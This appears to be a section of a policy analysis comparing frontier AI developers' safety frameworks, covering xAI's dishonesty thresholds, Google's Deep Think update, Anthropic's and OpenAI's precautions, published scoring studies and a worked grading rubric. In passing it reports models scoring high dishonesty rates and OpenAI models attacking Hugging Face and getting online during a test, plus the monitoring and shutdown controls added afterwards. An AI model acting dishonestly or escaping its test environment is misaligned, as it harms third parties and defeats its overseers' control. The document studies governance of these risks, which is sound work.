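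xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, by Gallagher's account. (She calls this an "honesty rate", but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if she means dishonesty.) The company had therefore kept its promise by one percentage point. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 3 points either way, so the model's true rate could easily have been above 50 per cent. The score also can't show whether xAI had made the model more honest or had trained it to do better on this test.

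A numerical limit can leave a case unsettled if the test conditions aren't specified. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page about another xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with the model's reasoning switched on and 63 per cent with it off. The model therefore meets the quoted 50 per cent limit only with reasoning on, and the limit doesn't specify which setting counts. The contents of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* list a test called "MASK-Rectified", so the company seems to have changed the measure too. A 50 per cent limit on a different test may be stricter or looser than the original.

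### Google's "material increase in performance"

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

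The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which the update had passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

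The score nearly triples, which looks like a material increase, but the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro because Deep Think is designed to reason for longer than the standard model. The quoted phrase is also unclear about what kind of performance counts. A model that has become much better at abstract puzzles may not have become better at designing weapons, and the purpose of a new evaluation is presumably to find out.

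Google's second answer matters more than its first because the quoted commitment is to evaluate and does not mention publishing the results. If Google tested the update properly before launch, it may have kept its promise even though outsiders could not read the tests. They could see the scores and the release dates, but could not establish which model was running, when Google did the extra evaluations or what those evaluations found. Google's side of the dispute is known mainly through its critics.

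The xAI and Google commitments, which both look like specific triggers, failed outsiders in different ways. xAI chose a number that anyone could check, then decided it didn't matter. Google's trigger contains a standard, because "material" leaves as much to judgement as "unreasonable" does in Diver's example of the commercial pilots.

### How Anthropic handled doubt

When Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had no clear evidence that its new model had crossed the threshold for biological risk, but it could no longer show that the risk was low. Critics could hardly call this a breach, because the company acted before it had proof that the safeguards were needed.

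In the same month, Anthropic narrowed what the stronger security standard covered. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard was meant to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Karnofsky's account of staff disagreeing about insiders suggests why people who had always read the standard narrowly might see the amendment as a clarification, while others saw it as a retreat. An outsider could still compare the two texts and see that the standard had become easier to meet just as it came into force.

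In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, the policy required an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic determined on 10 February that the model did not cross the threshold. It admitted, however, that ruling out that capability was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

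METR's criticisms of the staff survey behind a similar finding that month show how subjective those assessments were. But a weak survey doesn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, and METR accepted that the risk was very low. An outsider could show that the evidence was weak, but not that Anthropic had broken its policy.

Anthropic had partly avoided this problem. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. "Clearly more capable" still calls for judgement, but ordinary test scores will often settle it, and anyone can check whether a report exists. The report may have been less demanding than a full affirmative case, but it gave outsiders something to examine while the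 company was unsure about the threshold.

The February 2026 rewrite of the policy created a new ambiguity about the same subject. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", where "progress" could mean either the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Readers pointed this out, and Anthropic chose the first meaning within six weeks. OpenAI, by contrast, explained what it had meant by its misalignment rule in the documentation for the same model that critics thought the rule applied to.

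### Acting on a danger outside the list

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy apparently no longer listed this risk, since Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months earlier.

Nothing in the policy's published history suggests that a clause required the restriction. Anthropic revised the policy twice that month, but neither revision added a trigger for cyber capabilities, and the new wording on pausing permits precautions without requiring any. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them.

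The best candidate for a binding duty is in the EU's Code of Practice, rather than in Anthropic's own policies. The Code required Anthropic to hold back a general release if it concluded that the release posed an unacceptable cyber risk. But Anthropic would have made that judgement by its own criteria, and in April the European Commission could not yet enforce the requirement with fines.

The Mythos restriction is good evidence that a developer may act on a serious danger without a specific trigger. It is weaker evidence for catch-all clauses, because Anthropic could have restricted the model even if its policy had never mentioned pausing. The company also had ordinary reasons to be careful, such as avoiding blame for a major cyberattack.

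OpenAI took a similar step in July. A few staff trying out a model trained for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it learned to build new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Long-range autonomy is only a Research Category in the Preparedness Framework, so it has no threshold of its own that required the pause.

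Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the slowdown in August in similarly general terms, writing that "we always said we would take action" if the company felt that its models' capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This is close to a bare catch-all clause, including in its reliance on what the company feels.

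It is harder to document the opposite case, in which a company knows about an unlisted danger and does nothing until it is too late. Persuasion is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But a critic would have to show that a model caused serious harm by persuading people, that OpenAI knew this was happening, and that its other policies failed to deal with it.

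The closest example is probably the Hugging Face breach. In February, the GPT-5.3-Codex card said that internal use of cyber-capable models was a growing concern and that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI read its framework as requiring no further safeguards until a model showed long-range autonomy. Five months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, reportedly working on their own for days.

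OpenAI already had better protections than it used in that test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Its monitoring covered internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

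This is an imperfect example of an unlisted risk, because the critics believed the framework did cover it. Even their reading might not have prevented the breach, since the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, which may not include a test. The damage was also far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. A general duty to act on unacceptable risk could have applied as early as February, but only if OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable. It concluded instead that it should "mature" its precautions before more capable systems arrived.

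After the breach, OpenAI wrote much more specific rules. On 18 November, it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has got online. OpenAI has also built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a limit an auditor could check by timing it. But OpenAI could write these rules so precisely because they address an escape that had already happened, and it knew how its models had got out.

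### Why failures of specific wording are easier to see

| Decision | Wording | Did a precaution follow? | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Specific, with a disputed condition | Partly; monitoring, but not in real time | Only if the critics' reading is right |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach, Critical level | Specific, with open terms | Yes, a two-week pause in some training, after the harm | No |
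| OpenAI, Astra, duty to halt | Specific, with an unclear end point | Yes, a partial pause | No |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Specific number | No | Yes, from xAI's own figures |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 Thinking | Specific number | None required | No; the reported score was within the limit |
| Google, Deep Think update | Specific event, general measure | Google says it ran more evaluations | No |
| Anthropic, stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Specific | Yes, before the evidence was clear | No |
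| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, automated research | Specific, but judged subjectively | Yes, a sabotage report under another promise | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | General permission | Yes, restricted access | No; the permission imposed no duty |
| OpenAI, long-running model, July 2026 | No specific trigger known | Yes, paused access | No clear duty to breach |

The only plain breach in the table involved the most exact wording. Breaches of exact wording are much easier to see, so this doesn't show that exact wording is breached most often. Suppose developers make equal numbers of specific and general promises, and in one year they break 10 of the specific ones and 40 of the general ones. If outsiders discover 90% of the broken specific promises and 10% of the broken general ones, they will hear about nine specific promises and four general ones. Developers will seem to break specific promises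 more than twice as often as general ones, although they broke general promises four times as often.

Successes have the opposite bias. Outsiders know about the Mythos restriction and OpenAI's July pause because the companies announced them, but a company that noticed an unlisted danger and carried on would have no reason to publish that. General wording therefore looks better than it should. The Midas Project, which supplied much of the evidence in three of these disputes, also looks for departures from published policies, so it will find more broken triggers than poor judgements.

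Comparing the specific triggers with one another avoids some of this bias. Anthropic took precautions in May 2025 because it could not rule the danger out, and OpenAI did so for the same reason with Astra and with the misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI required positive evidence of long-range autonomy, it did not apply the disputed safeguards. The exactness of the wording doesn't explain this difference, because all these triggers depended on capabilities that nobody could measure well.

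A drafter could settle the matter with one sentence that treats a model as having met a trigger until the developer can show that it has not. Under that rule, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading, because the company had no robust test to rule out long-range autonomy. Anthropic might also have had to write the affirmative case for Opus 4.6. But the rule would impose safeguards on some harmless models, and on more of them each year if new models outgrow tests faster than developers can replace them.

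## Scoring robustness and verifiability together

If developers had to give up verifiability to gain robustness, frameworks that score well on one should tend to score badly on the other. Published scores allow a rough check of this. The most detailed are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, first posted in December 2025.

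The researchers scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pause pledge.

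### Twelve frameworks compared

Some of the criteria for unlisted risks cover whether a developer searches for unknown dangers before release, for instance through open-ended testing, and whether it watches for new ones afterwards and has a way to add them to its assessments. Other criteria cover whether the developer has defined how much risk it will accept. Without that definition, an outsider can't show that the developer accepted too much.

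| Developer | Searching before release | Watching for new risks after release | Defining acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 9% |
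| Naver | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 3% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two columns order the developers, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation with defining acceptable risk is about −0.23 for searching before release and about 0.20 for watching for new risks after release. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which with only twelve developers requires a correlation of roughly 0.59 in either direction.

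The individual scores make these figures even less reliable. Nine developers scored zero for searching before release, so the negative correlation depends on the other three, which scored 10 per cent or less. Without Meta, the positive correlation falls to about −0.06. Commitments to outside audits, another aspect of verifiability, correlate with watching for new risks at about 0.27, which is also too weak to mean much.

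The broader scores are much more closely related. The developers rank in almost the same order on risk identification as a whole as on risk analysis as a whole, with a correlation of about 0.92. This doesn't rule out a trade-off, because a trade-off constrains only developers that have already made the easy improvements. Suppose robustness and verifiability are each scored out of 10, but no framework can score more than 15 in total. Three developers that scored 2 and 2, 4 and 4, and 6 and 6 would show a perfect positive correlation, and each could still improve on both. A developer that scored 8 and 7 could raise one score only by lowering the other. No developer in the study scored above 50 per cent in any of the four parts, so all of them may have plenty of room to improve on both.

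The overall effort a company puts into its framework could also produce a high correlation. A company that assigns ten people to the work will probably write more about everything than a company that assigns one. The researchers say they scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A longer document therefore has more chances to earn credit.

Meta's framework has the highest scores for watching for new risks and for defining acceptable risk, but leading on both may mean little. Meta sets no interval for the workshops in which it looks for new risks, and it defines acceptable risk mainly by listing catastrophic outcomes, without saying how probable an outcome would have to be for Meta to stop.

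The total scores barely measure how developers handle unlisted risks, because the criteria on searching for them before release and watching for them afterwards together make up only 6.25 per cent of the total. A developer could ignore unlisted risks and still score 93.75 per cent.

The study has no separate criterion for a catch-all clause. The closest is whether a developer will stop if its safeguards fall short. Microsoft, which promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, scored 25 per cent. xAI, which wrote only that it "may" shut a system down, scored 50 per cent. The criterion also covered other things, such as whether a company would withdraw a model already in use. Still, it is odd that xAI scored higher than Microsoft under a method meant to mark down discretionary language.

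### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of fixed weights. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. For that area they used SaferAI's four-part structure and drew on evidence from SaferAI, so the index is not a fully independent check on the earlier study.

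Each reviewer gave a company one grade for the whole area and decided how much each part mattered. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but each received a D− because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. xAI, which had a framework, scored only one step higher than these two companies. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

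The index's advice strongly favours verifiability. It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. It also recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds externally enforceable and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. The reviewers were concerned that, without numbers, the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

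The index's main recommendations don't include searching for dangers outside a developer's own list. A company could make every threshold measurable and still have a closed list. Under the separate heading of risk assessment, one reviewer did complain about an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of discussion of how companies choose risks. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer gave credit for a broader duty.

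Both sets of grades also go out of date when a developer rewrites its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of published frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the developer's account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed and in which direction. This was more common for weakenings (70 per cent) than for strengthenings (52 per cent).

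These figures have some limits because Zhu counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, and only Zhu checked the initial coding, which an AI system did. But the study gives graders a good reason to tie each grade to a particular version. They could also reward developers that make changes easy to find. Anthropic, for example, has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its policy from version 2.2 onward.

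### One developer, three policies

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed allows a more direct test, because a grader can keep the developer the same and change only the wording. Imagine a developer choosing between three drafts. The bare duty is a single sentence:

> We will act whenever the risk from one of our models appears unacceptable.

The closed list covers the areas that most frameworks focus on, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

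> Before each release, our head of safety will run our published tests for weapons, cyber and autonomous capabilities. If a model exceeds the limit on any test, we will not release it until the matching safeguard passes its own published test. We publish every limit, its safety margin and our reasons for choosing it. An outside auditor will rerun the tests each year.

The combined policy keeps the whole list and adds a general duty:

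> If anyone reports a serious risk that the list does not cover, the head of safety will decide within 14 days whether it is acceptable and write a dated finding with reasons. We will not release the model until an outside reviewer with full access has published a comment on the finding. If the risk is unacceptable, we will not release the model until we have made the risk acceptable. This paragraph does not excuse any duty in the list.

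Suppose the developer plans a 1 May release for a model that can manage people's savings. On 3 March, a tester runs thousands of copies at once, each with its own account, and notices that they all respond to bad news by selling the same shares within seconds. If millions of people used the model, a minor scare could become a market crash. The model is below the limit on every listed test.

Under the closed list, the developer may release the model on 1 May, and the auditor will correctly report that the developer kept its promises. The developer's managers might still delay the release, but the policy doesn't require them to.

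The bare duty covers the danger. The managers meet, decide that customers will probably choose different settings and so won't all sell at once, and release the model, but outsiders see only the release.

Under the combined policy, the head of safety must write a finding by 17 March. Suppose the finding calls the risk acceptable for the same reason, and the outside reviewer replies that nobody has tested the model with different settings. The developer can still release the model on 1 May, but by then customers and financial regulators can read the objection. If the developer releases the model without the finding or the reviewer's comment, anyone who knows the dates can show that the developer broke its promise.

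This depends on the tester noticing the problem. If nobody reports it, no finding is due, and the combined policy works exactly like the closed list.

The grades below are the author's own, and another grader could reasonably move most of them by one step.

| Criterion | Bare duty | Closed list | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | D | E | C |
| Compliance | F | C | C |
| Transparency | E | A | B |
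| External scrutiny | F | C | B |

For robustness, the bare duty gets some credit for covering every danger, but it has no safety margins, no backup tests and no plan for mistakes. The closed list has margins that help if the developer slightly misjudges a listed capability, but it offers no protection against unlisted risks. The combined policy has the same margins and a response to any danger that somebody reports. Its grade is limited because nobody has to look for such dangers or test whether the policy itself would fail.

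Compliance is how likely the developer's staff are to do what the policy requires. The bare duty makes nobody responsible. The other two policies make the head of safety responsible and bar a release until certain steps are complete, but neither assigns anyone inside the company to oversee that person or gives staff a reason to welcome a delay.

The closed list is the most transparent because it gives exact tests, limits and reasons. The combined policy is just as clear about the listed dangers, but it doesn't define "serious" or "acceptable" for unlisted ones. The bare duty is short and easy to read, so it scores slightly above an F.

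The bare duty involves no outside review. Under the closed list, an auditor checks the tests, but no expert considers whether they are the right ones. The combined policy adds a reviewer who can criticise the head of safety's reasoning, but only after someone reports an unlisted risk.

### Adding up the grades

If an A is worth 5 points and each lower grade is worth one point less, down to 0 for an F, the three policies compare as follows.

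| Method | Bare duty | Closed list | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Lowest grade | F | E | C |
| Average, if the clause earns robustness credit only with a search | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest grade, with the same condition | F | E | E |

The bare duty scores higher than the closed list on robustness alone. Averaging all four grades puts the closed list far above the bare duty and only half a point below the combined policy, because the list's excellent transparency makes up for its poor robustness. Scoring each by its lowest grade puts the closed list two grades below the combined policy and only one above the bare duty.

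The search condition is there because a catch-all clause adds little if the developer rarely notices unlisted risks. Without a required search, the bare duty's robustness falls to an F and the combined policy's falls to an E, the same as the closed list's. The combined policy then loses its lead under both methods. If the developer added a search every three months by outside testers who had not seen the list, the combined policy's robustness might rise to a B. It would then average 3.75 and have a lowest grade of C.

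Withholding all the credit may be too harsh, since the tester in the example found the problem without a formal search. A grader could reduce the credit instead. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, multiplies a policy framework's score by 0.9 if it exempts defence and security. In some cases it also halves the score of a framework with only partial reach. If a grader halved the extra credit for the combined policy's clause, the policy would get a D for robustness and an average of 3.25, slightly ahead of the closed list.

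The choice of method also changes the rankings of real companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34 per cent to 33. Ranking companies by their weakest part instead would put OpenAI ahead by 28 per cent to 21, and xAI would drop from joint eighth to joint last because it scored only 5 per cent for treating risks. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic leads OpenAI overall by 2.66 points to 2.28, but the two would tie if ranked by their weakest area, where both received a D+.

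Averages suit qualities that can substitute for each other. Better monitoring may partly make up for a weaker filter, but a precise biology test does nothing to control a model that could crash the stock market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) similarly does not let a country's strengths in areas such as innovation offset weak provisions on safety or rights unnoticed. However, if the lowest grade sets the overall score, one mistaken grade can determine the whole result, and a developer would gain nothing from improving any other part of its framework.

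### Where graders go wrong

The easiest mistake is to give credit for wording alone. A grader may raise the robustness grade because a clause covers "any serious risk" without asking what would happen if such a risk appeared. In the example, the bare duty led to a meeting that the managers might have held anyway. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" should likewise earn little credit unless the company can show that the wording changes what its staff do. To check this, a grader could ask the developer for a past case or run a drill with an invented danger.

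Graders can also count the same vagueness more than once. The combined policy loses a grade for transparency because "acceptable" has no fixed meaning. Suppose a grader then takes a grade off robustness because the head of safety might interpret the word too loosely, and another off compliance because staff might not know what it requires. These two extra deductions lower the average from 3.5 to 3.0 and eliminate the policy's lead over the closed list. A vague policy can have several real faults. The bare duty, for example, uses an unclear term and also names no one responsible. But the grader should be able to point to a separate fault for each lost grade.

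A subtler mistake is to penalise a general clause that leaves the specific duties intact. An auditor can check the weapons test in the same way under the closed list and the combined policy, even though the closed list has an A for transparency and the combined policy a B. The closed list gets its A partly because it makes no promises, clear or unclear, about unlisted risks.

Grading each danger separately would avoid this. For the listed dangers, an outsider can check the same things under either policy. For the market crash, an outsider can check nothing under the closed list, but the combined policy provides a dated finding, reasons and a reviewer's comment. The combined policy should therefore get at least as high a transparency grade as the closed list. An A would raise its average to 3.75, even without a search.

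That argument works only for a one-way clause. If the general duty could excuse a breach of a listed one, the grader should lower the transparency grade for the whole policy, including the list.
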